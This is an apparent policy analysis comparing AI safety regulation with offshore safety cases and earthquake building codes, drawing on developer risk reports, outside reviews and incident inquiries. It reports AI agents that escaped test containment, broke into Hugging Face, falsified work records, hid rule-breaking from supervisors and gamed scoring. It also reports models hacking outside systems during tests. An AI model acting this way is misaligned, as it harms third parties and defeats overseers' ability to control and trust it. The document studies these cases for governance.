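On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, and 167 people died. Workers had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. That night a second pump failed, and the crew started the first one without knowing that its valve was missing. The operator had a system of written permits to prevent such mistakes. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that staff often did not follow the system and that the company's own checks had not revealed this.

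Cullen recommended replacing Britain's detailed offshore rules with a regime modelled on Norway's, which dated from reforms after the Alexander L. Kielland disaster of 1980. The operator of each British installation now has to write a safety case, a documented argument, usually several hundred pages long, that the installation is safe enough. The operator must satisfy the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the government regulator, that it has used sound methods to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and to choose controls for each one. The safety case also explains who is in command, how the company checks safety-critical equipment, and how workers helped prepare the document.

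The safety case regulations do not define an acceptable level of risk. Operators must reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An accident is not in itself a breach of the regulations, but it can lead HSE to investigate whether the operator's analysis and management were as rigorous as the law requires.

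Britain kept many specific rules alongside the safety case. HSE's guidance on evacuation, for example, calls for enclosed lifeboats with places for 150% of the people on board, unless the operator can justify another standard.

The United States adopted plan requirements later and checked them less closely. Its offshore regulator proposed one in 2006 but did not issue it until six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010. At first, operators audited themselves. Coglianese and the committee report that operators seemed more interested in documenting their programmes than in applying them, and tended to use standardised programmes rather than tailor them to their own facilities. The regulator then required outside audits. It could not accredit the auditors itself, so it delegated accreditation to a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association.

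HSE's offshore division had about 125 people for some 320 installations, including specialists in well engineering, electrical control and human factors. The American pipeline regulator, by contrast, has reported trouble hiring inspectors with the right engineering skills because private companies pay more. An AI regulator would have the same problem, and the pay gap would probably be wider.

The committee chose the cases to illustrate regulatory designs and did not try to rank their safety, so none of this proves that the British regime prevents more disasters.

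### Do plan requirements reduce harm?

The best-known statistical evidence comes from pollution regulation. During the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to analyse their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used the differences between states to estimate the effect on about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants covered by the requirement cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than expected without it. The effect faded after about six years.

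The effect may have faded because managers writing their first plans found cheap improvements they had previously overlooked, which left fewer to find later. Managers may also have started to treat planning as a routine. Either explanation would matter for AI, where a law has to keep working as models change.

The study is a limited guide to catastrophic risk. Factories reported their own releases, and the states that passed these laws may have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure. Toxic releases are also frequent enough for researchers to count, and managers have a reason to reduce them because they often waste materials the factory has paid for. Researchers have far less data on rare disasters, and managers have less reason to prevent them.

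Regulators can partly make up for this by studying near misses. The American offshore regulator set up a voluntary, confidential system for reporting them. The National Academies warn that such data may not track major accidents closely enough to support an enforceable target, but think the data can help regulators and companies see whether a plan is working. Near misses in AI would include cases in which a model evaded a safeguard without hurting anyone.

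### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case for an AI model has the same basic parts as one for a platform. The claim is what the developer wants a reviewer to accept, for example that the model is very unlikely to help a novice make a virus. The evidence might be test results, monitoring records or trials with people. The argument is the developer's reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, and under what assumptions.

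Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things to safety cases that a frontier developer has published. The company first released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), along with an internal review and one by the nonprofit evaluator METR. In February 2026, Anthropic published the first full report under its current policy and said it expected to issue one every three to six months.

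One of that report's claims was about the danger that AI might automate AI research, so that models improve faster than people can make them safe. The table breaks the claim into its parts.

| Part of the case | The February 2026 report | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research is very low | Does this cover every model the company is using? |
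| Argument | The models cannot yet take over the work of researchers | Could the danger arrive before they can? |
| Evidence | Mainly a survey of 16 staff | Are the answers reliable, and what else would show the same thing? |

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised both the evidence and the argument in Anthropic's report. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it. Neither the report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the text.

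A bigger survey would have fixed only part of this. If 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of the whole staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. If 300 all gave the same answer, that figure would fall to 1%. But a bigger survey wouldn't correct a mistaken view that the staff shared about what their models could do. And no survey about full automation could fill the gap in the argument.

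The reviewer also has to check how the claims fit together. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and is unknown to the company. Another is that, if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is somewhat likely to be mitigated.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance that a model is misaligned and has hidden it from every test, and that safeguards would fail to contain the model 40% of the time. The combined risk is 0.8%. But a model that had hidden its aims from every test might also be good at hiding from monitors. If safeguards failed 90% of the time against such a model, the risk would be 1.8%. A reviewer therefore has to judge the safeguards on the assumption that the model is misaligned and the tests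 missed it.

An outside reviewer who sees only the written case can find gaps in its reasoning but cannot see evidence the company omitted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not redact anything. After reviewing the 2025 trial run, METR had already cautioned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

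### How developers' own plans have fared

In August 2026, the advocacy group ARI wrote that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" over the previous two years. ARI gave no examples, but the companies' public documents support much of this claim.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The current version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic says of those recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". That is a weaker promise, though a company might defend it by arguing that pausing alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead.

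OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and would first check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Critics have faulted Google for making Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation, despite having promised to publish such reports for important new models. Google described the release as experimental.

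Not every revision weakens a plan. Anthropic lists each version of its policy with a marked-up comparison to the previous one, so outsiders can see what changed. But versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 all took effect within ten weeks in the spring and summer of 2026. Between its February and August reports, the company changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Even if each change was an improvement, a threshold that a company can rewrite between reports is not much of a fixed limit.

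A good plan also fails if nobody carries it out. Anthropic uses classifiers to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on contractors' feedback conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. As with Piper Alpha's permits, the precaution existed, but the company took a long time to notice that it was not in use. Unlike the platform's operator, Anthropic found and disclosed the gap without a disaster.

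There are successes too. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for defeating its own biological and chemical weapons filters that would match everything outside participants in its bug bounty programme could find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, after it compared an automated system with several months of bounty results and judged for itself that it had met the goal.

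Regular reporting has also revealed information that no law would have required developers to disclose. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes how Anthropic's August report revealed an unreleased model, more capable than Claude Mythos 5, that staff were already using heavily. Anthropic also raised its estimate of one kind of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems during tests. Safety plans are supposed to take account of near misses in this way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was at first sceptical of these reports but was won over by how much they disclose. He also complains that the August report concedes objections to its reasoning without changing its conclusions.

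### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is the clearest example of a developer applying its own plan. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The table shows the company's position through 2026.

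| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | AI has made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Risk report, private version | The best estimate is just under 2, and more than 2 is plausible |
| 26 October | Filing for the company's share sale | The company may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
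| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

METR, which saw the private version, thought the public version understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell how close the company was to its own limit, or that it thought it might already have passed that limit.

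The number is also very uncertain. In the main analysis of its separate assessment of October's progress, METR found that benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. An official enforcing a limit of 2 could have used that evidence to support either decision.

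Informed readers disagreed as well. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. By November, Cotra thought it had, as she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Basing the decision on expectations makes sense because benchmark results show a faster pace only after the research behind them is finished. But it also makes the decision harder to check, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it. Its forecasts are among the evidence that METR could not publish.

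Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy describes plans to record all critical development work, use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test alignment more systematically. On 10 November, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more later.

### Following a plan and having a good one

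In *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for plan requirements on the grounds that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for lawmakers to set fixed barriers. They compare a rule that makes each company manage its own risks to a dog's leash, which allows free movement within limits but protects people only if someone holds it. They expect this kind of regulation to need continual human oversight.

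ARI objects that companies have no standard to meet if they can define safety on their own terms. Both sides want every developer to have a published plan, but they differ over who decides what the plan must achieve. Under ARI's proposal, developers would contribute their expertise to federal minimum standards, but officials would write the standards and have the final say.

ARI would have officials check both compliance (whether a developer follows its plan) and adequacy (whether the plan is good enough). A compliance check should catch problems like the missing weapons filters, since an inspector could compare the company's description of its filters with its records of where they ran. METR's criticism of the February report was about adequacy, because Anthropic had published the report as promised but its reasoning was weak.

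Illinois's yearly audits will mostly check compliance. To check whether a plan is adequate, an auditor needs a standard to compare it with. A regulator could set minimum standards, but then it, rather than the legislature, would have to choose between specifying methods and specifying results. To prevent the theft of model weights, for example, it could require every plan to include hardware security keys, or it could require every plan to lead to defences that a skilled team cannot break in ninety days.

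Britain's offshore rule offers a way to judge whether a safety plan is adequate without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would list the precautions it had considered, such as a smaller initial release or stricter filters, and justify each one it rejected. Officials could compare the answers, so if one company ran its filters on contractors' conversations, another would have to explain why it did not. This would push careless companies towards the best current practice.

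Requiring a safety plan would do less if the best current practice were too weak. A developer could then adopt every reasonable precaution and still have a model that nobody should release. British safety regulators deal with this problem by treating some risks as unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing them, which brings back an outcome target for the worst cases.

Officials and developers will sometimes disagree about whether a safeguard is enough, and the evidence may not settle the question. ARI proposes stopping further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. This gives a developer a strong reason to produce better evidence, but an overcautious official could hold up a safe model for months. Under laws like California's, the developer can go ahead while the dispute continues.

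## Can AI requirements be revised after failures, as building codes are?

Governments can change AI rules after a failure, and some changes could come much faster than in construction. But building codes improve because earthquakes leave survivors, wreckage and measurements that many people can study, and frontier AI failures provide only part of this kind of evidence. The best test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

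### From damaged buildings to a new code

After a large earthquake, engineers survey the damage and compare it with instrument records of the shaking. Researchers test possible explanations in laboratories and on computers. Committees of engineers, builders and officials then draft a change to the building code and vote on it. The change binds builders only where a government adopts it.

The instruments are important because damage alone doesn't show why a building failed. It may have been weaker than the code's writers intended, or the ground may have shaken harder than they assumed. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 produced hundreds of records, and Poland recounts that they showed much stronger shaking than engineers had expected. Better construction details alone would not have corrected that error. Engineers needed a new way to decide how much shaking to design for, and by 1980 they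 had developed the method that still underlies the International Building Code.

Making older buildings safer took far longer, because a new code mostly applies to new construction. If a city replaces one building in fifty each year, half of its buildings will still predate a new code 25 years later. Engineers also learned of this problem from the San Fernando earthquake, but ASCE 41, the standard for existing buildings, appeared only 35 years later. Even now, an owner may not have to assess or strengthen an old building unless another law requires it. The Northridge earthquake damaged one old concrete building a few months before work to strengthen it was due to start.

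### Two collapsed buildings in Christchurch

On 22 February 2011, an earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 185 people, 115 of them in the CTV building, a six-storey office block from the 1980s. Council officials had inspected the building after an earlier earthquake in September 2010 and allowed people to keep using it. The government set up a Royal Commission, an independent inquiry that could compel witnesses to testify. In December 2012, the commission reported that the building's design broke the rules of its time, that the engineer lacked the necessary experience and supervision, and that the council should not have issued a permit.

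Another 18 people died in the Pyne Gould building, which dated from the 1960s. The commission found that the building's design had complied with the rules of the time. A stricter code for new buildings would have saved neither building. Preventing the CTV collapse required enforcing the existing code, while preventing the Pyne Gould collapse required a law that covered older structures.

| Earthquake | Change to the rules | Time after the earthquake |
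|---|---|---|
| San Fernando, 1971 | Stronger design for essential buildings | 5 years |
| San Fernando, 1971 | New way to set the design shaking | About 9 years |
| San Fernando, 1971 | National standard for strengthening older buildings | 35 years |
| Christchurch, 2011 | Design shaking for the region raised by about a third | 3 months |
| Christchurch, 2011 | National deadlines for strengthening the weakest older buildings | Over 6 years |

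Officials can quickly raise a numerical requirement or withdraw an approval, but working out a better design takes years. After a type of welded joint cracked in the Northridge earthquake, officials removed it from the model code within eight months, but a list of approved replacements took eleven years.

Building codes can improve after failures because society survives those failures, similar ones recur, investigators can inspect what broke, and engineers everywhere can read the findings.

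### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and it had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent, a running copy of a model that can take actions on a computer, was supposed to work without contacting the others or the internet. But some tasks were impossible, and agents looked for other ways to get a passing score on them.

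METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. Many agents researched ways to falsify the records of their work, on the mistaken assumption that the scoring system would read them. It did not, so the attack did not improve their scores.

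OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, security staff responding to an outage fixed the weaknesses they knew about, which happened to erase the board. The leaders of that response did not know how the agents had been using the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July. It says its monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had not applied that monitoring to these tests.

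OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and exceed a certain capability. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI announced these rules five weeks after it disclosed its role, far sooner than any building code changed after the San Fernando earthquake.

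### How far AI meets the conditions for learning

Society easily survived this failure, in which the agents obtained credentials and some private data but caused no reported injuries. A member of the investigating team warned on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last" major warning shot. New Zealand could hold an inquiry into a building collapse that killed 115 people because its institutions still worked. If an AI system caused a pandemic or permanently escaped human control, regulators might not have a comparable chance to revise the rules.

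Smaller failures do recur. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three break-ins by its own models (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). That is about one in 47,000 runs, too rare for a test of a few thousand runs to find reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, 2026, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*).

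These cases let researchers look for patterns, but the models change between failures. The main OpenAI model in the July incident was an internal one the company never meant to release. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training that rewarded cheating and persistence. That explanation may help other developers, but they cannot assume the same fix will work on a different model.

Investigators of an AI failure can have much richer evidence than investigators of a collapsed building. Wijk and colleagues had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. But agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. The evidence was also far too much for three people to read in six days at OpenAI's offices, so the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

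Their inquiry focused on one week in July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes. METR wants fuller investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the proposed fixes address the cause. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, although a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

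Other developers can learn only from what OpenAI lets them see. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, though their private version had over a hundred. Wijk and colleagues say the report omits nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge making some editorial decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite outsiders in, whereas the Royal Commission did not depend on the goodwill of the CTV building's designers.

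### Faster recalls and harder ones

A developer can withdraw or update a model on its own servers for every user at once. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, and two weeks later they agreed to restore access with a new safeguard (Michigan Public, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, 2026). No city could close, strengthen and reopen a type of building in two weeks. Developers can also search their logs for earlier cases once they know what to look for, as Anthropic did, whereas engineers found most of the joints broken in the Loma Prieta earthquake only when they inspected buildings after a second earthquake.

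Copies of a model also share its flaws. Buildings of the same design differ in soil, welds and maintenance, so a moderate earthquake usually damages only some of them. But thousands of agents running the same model can respond to the same pressure in the same way at the same time. Although some agents refused to take part in July, hundreds joined within days.

A developer that openly releases a model's weights cannot recall them. People can remove the model's safeguards and keep running their own copies after the developer has published a safer version. Older buildings pose less of a problem because a council at least knows where they are. OpenAI expects openly released models to be about as capable as its July agents soon. A rule written after such a model fails would come too late for the copies already in circulation, so most of the checking has to happen before release.

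### A serious incident below the reporting threshold

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when the break-in happened, but state officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A bill analysis from the California Legislature records that, before passing the law, legislators limited some types of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm", which is roughly like requiring engineers to report collapsed buildings but not cracked ones.

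OpenAI notified the European authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation either. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that other developers may have had similar failures without disclosing them.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which impose general duties that long predate SB 53. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face hack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators full details. *California sues OpenAI, seeking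 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up related profits. OpenAI replied that every major developer faces the same challenge and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Even some basic facts are in dispute. OpenAI has said publicly that its own monitoring led it to the attack and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. An independent body with access to both companies' records could settle this quickly.

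In Washington, the incident prompted proposals of nearly every kind:

- A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).
- Another House bill would set security standards for AI agents (Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).
- A Senate bill would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
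- A bipartisan bill would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

None of these had become law by early December. The White House acted faster, though without legislation. In October, after the voluntary accord in September, its AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) links that demand to a different failure, in which an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form found the real one online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

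### Tools for faster revision

Reports of near misses would let regulators judge a new rule long before a disaster. Suppose a developer loses control of its agents 80 times a year and a new rule halves that rate. The developer would then have about 10 incidents over the next three months instead of 20, and a fall that large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time if the rule had no effect. If regulators could count only disasters that happen once every twenty years on average, they would need 60 years without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. Near misses are still an imperfect substitute, partly because better reporting can raise the count while safety improves.

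Public databases already collect AI failures, but they rely mostly on news stories and what companies choose to publish. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for example, is an entry with an AI-generated summary in a monitor that classifies events as incidents or hazards. People can use such a database to find known cases, but not failures that a developer kept quiet.

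Companies have good reason to keep quiet about failures, since California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own admissions and research. Aviation offers a partial answer. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The board that investigates American air crashes does not write the rules or punish airlines, and people suing for damages cannot use its reports as evidence. A similar system for AI could protect prompt, honest reports while letting prosecutors pursue concealment and recklessness.

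Under ARI's proposed federal law, a regulator would review the minimum standards, and the computing threshold that determines who must follow them, on a fixed cycle. The International Building Code's three-year cycle would be too slow for AI. Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and report material changes within four business days, so that officials could see when progress was too fast for the review cycle.

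Under ARI's plan, the minimum level of safety could rise but never fall, which would stop companies from quietly weakening their commitments under competitive pressure. Technical requirements could still change as long as the public's margin of safety did not shrink. Without that flexibility, regulators could not drop any requirement, and a rule like that would have kept the welded joint in the building code. But regulators would have to compare the safety margins under the old and new rules, and nobody can yet measure those margins well.

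For dangers that the standards did not anticipate, senior officials could order a developer to halt work or recall a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent. Such an order would be fast enough for many emergencies, but only after someone had noticed them. In July, the agents took about three days to get from a new message board to Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took another eight days to notice.

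The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law that no longer makes sense, but it could also leave no federal rules if Congress were deadlocked. Letting individual technical rules expire after a short time, while keeping the law that authorises them in force, would carry less of that risk.

### Fixing the last failure

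After a vivid disaster, legislators may pass rules that cost too much or miss the next danger. After the Christchurch earthquake, New Zealand set deadlines for owners to strengthen weak buildings across the country, even in places with little earthquake risk. In 2025 the government said it would narrow the scheme because of its cost. Fable's new safeguard had a drawback too, since Anthropic said it would block some harmless requests. One security executive complained that government restrictions had made such models harder to use for defence.

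Requiring stronger isolation for tests would help prevent another incident like the July break-in, but researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone will not be enough as agents improve. The model that submitted visa applications already had access to a live website, so it did not need to break out of anything to use the site when the practice version failed.

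Legislators could also make testing less informative. If they required every evaluation to run with the safeguards customers get, models would refuse some dangerous tasks, and developers would underestimate what those models could do for someone who removed the safeguards. Requiring tests to be monitored would avoid this problem, because a monitor can stop an agent without changing the ability being measured. A heavy penalty for any accident during testing could also persuade a developer to test less.

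The House shutdown bill appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure and a month before the technical reports. Acting that early is less of a problem for an emergency power than for a rule on how to train or isolate models, because officials can stop a dangerous activity before they know its cause. They can also immediately require companies to report incidents and preserve records. A rule meant to remove the cause should wait until investigators have found it, as the engineers waited before replacing the welded joint.

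## Which approach is safer when failure modes are poorly understood?

When nobody knows how a frontier model will fail, the safest approach is probably to require firms to submit a safety plan that the regulator can reject, along with a few cheap prescribed precautions and tight limits on models people have little experience with. Prescriptive requirements and performance targets both depend on knowledge that nobody has about the worst risks. Requiring a plan means the regulator needs less of that knowledge, but it relies heavily on the firm.

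### What each design needs to know

A prescriptive requirement works only if its author knows what causes the failure, because the required step has to block that cause. A performance target needs a way to measure the outcome before anyone gets hurt. A safety plan requirement depends on the firm being able to analyse its own risks and willing to act on what it finds.

The table applies these tests to three harms. Loss of control means a model acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot reliably stop it. The July attack on Hugging Face was a small example. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, and tried to hide it.

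| Harm | Prescriptive requirement: do people know the causes? | Performance target: can anyone measure the outcome? | Safety plan requirement: is the firm able and willing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Mostly, though attackers find new routes | Partly; a hired team can imitate ordinary attackers but not the best state ones | Able, and fairly willing, because the firm would lose a valuable asset |
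| Help with biological weapons | Partly; filters block known kinds of request, but nobody is sure which help matters most | Poorly; two studies of novices reached almost opposite answers | Partly able, because governments know more about attackers; less willing, because others bear the harm |
| Loss of human control | Poorly; developers have mostly found causes after incidents | Poorly; models can often recognise tests | Partly able at best; competition discourages delay |

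No design in the table deals well with loss of control. Under a plan requirement, a firm can at least change its precautions as soon as it learns something, without waiting for a new law. But a firm that doesn't understand its model can write a sincere plan that misses the danger.

### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin by requiring frontier AI developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. They also recommend that regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers do this, perhaps with some officials working permanently in the companies' offices, and that governments urgently build up their own expertise. As good practices emerge, they argue, more specific rules should replace the principles.

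Their argument rests on seven assumptions. Risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are new, so a detailed rule could easily require the wrong thing. Developers are best placed to invent better practices because they employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them full access to models. But developers also have commercial reasons to spend too little on safety, so they need oversight. Regulators lack expertise and information, yet they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Finally, the few companies concerned can tolerate some legal uncertainty.

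The chapter dates from 2024, and the table compares each assumption with what has happened since.

| Assumption | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | More than a thousand agents escaped containment in a safety test, and many joined an attack on another company | Yes |
| Many safety practices are new | One kind of safety training improved a model's test score but not its behaviour in separate audits | Mostly, but some useful precautions already exist |
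| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Outsiders have found important flaws, but often needed developers' records to do it | Mostly |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public's | OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some commitments depend on what competitors do | Yes |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | California alleges that OpenAI refused to give its investigators full details of the July attack | Yes |
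| Regulators judge practices better than they write rules | METR found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, but experts still disagreed about whether its models had crossed a threshold | Unproven |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation | Yes for the largest, less clearly for others |

The assumption that officials can judge practices matters most, because the whole approach depends on their ability to tell a good plan from a bad one. METR is not a regulator, but it probably has more relevant expertise than most governments. It could show that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, even though it could not prove the conclusion wrong. An official can likewise send back a plan because its argument has a gap, without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

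She needs the legal power to do so, which the American state laws do not give anyone. They let developers choose their methods, as Schuett and colleagues advise, but omit the close oversight meant to make that freedom safe. They also omit the principle itself, a requirement that developers reduce risk to an acceptable level.

Some prescriptive rules could also rely on existing technology, which weakens the argument that safety practices are too new to prescribe. OpenAI says that monitoring software it already had would have given early warning of the July break-in, but the company had not switched it on for those tests. A rule requiring monitoring whenever agents use software tools would have needed no new science. Schuett and colleagues accept that governments can already write some specific rules, such as what information developers must report.

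Commercial pressure is harder to interpret as evidence for either approach. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as favouring a pause or slowdown if others did the same. Evidently both see a danger but will not address it alone. Schuett and colleagues admit that commercial pressure could support either kind of rule, because a company under pressure may interpret a principle to suit itself or, like the diesel engine makers, comply with a precise rule while defeating its purpose.

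They would prefer more detailed rules from the start if adequate safety measures already existed, if people outside the companies could improve those measures as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty were a priority. American nuclear regulation took the opposite path to the one they recommend, starting with concrete rules written by the government's own experts and becoming more principle-based later. An AI regulator would struggle to copy that because most of the experts work for the companies.

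### Minimum standards set by government

ARI thinks companies should not decide for themselves what counts as safe. Its binding federal standards would cover five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. In each area, a developer would have to explain why its tests are sufficient, which results would make it act, and when it would notify the government.

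ARI's proposal addresses a weakness in plan requirements, which is that the whole industry's practice may be too weak. Officials would use current practice as evidence of what is feasible, but could require more. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the next set of standards could require the others to match it.

However, someone has to know enough to write the standards. ARI would base them on capabilities and conduct rather than on "hypothetical or supposed capabilities". This protects developers from speculative rules, but the standards will tend to lag behind dangers nobody has seen. To address this, ARI would require government examiners to immediately report any imminent severe risk that the standards miss, which could justify an emergency order. This works only if the examiners recognise the risk in time.

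Governments also have to decide whom to cover when they don't know which models will be dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for selecting companies rather than models, for example by their research spending. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used less computing than the usual American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Rules for a whole company would also cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. ARI uses both tests, covering developers that have trained or begun training a model above the threshold and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

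Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty. This gives legislators another reason to favour requirements that produce test records and incident reports. Officials can learn from these even when a company's safeguards fail, but they learn very little from a certificate that the company used an approved method.

### Private regulators working to public goals

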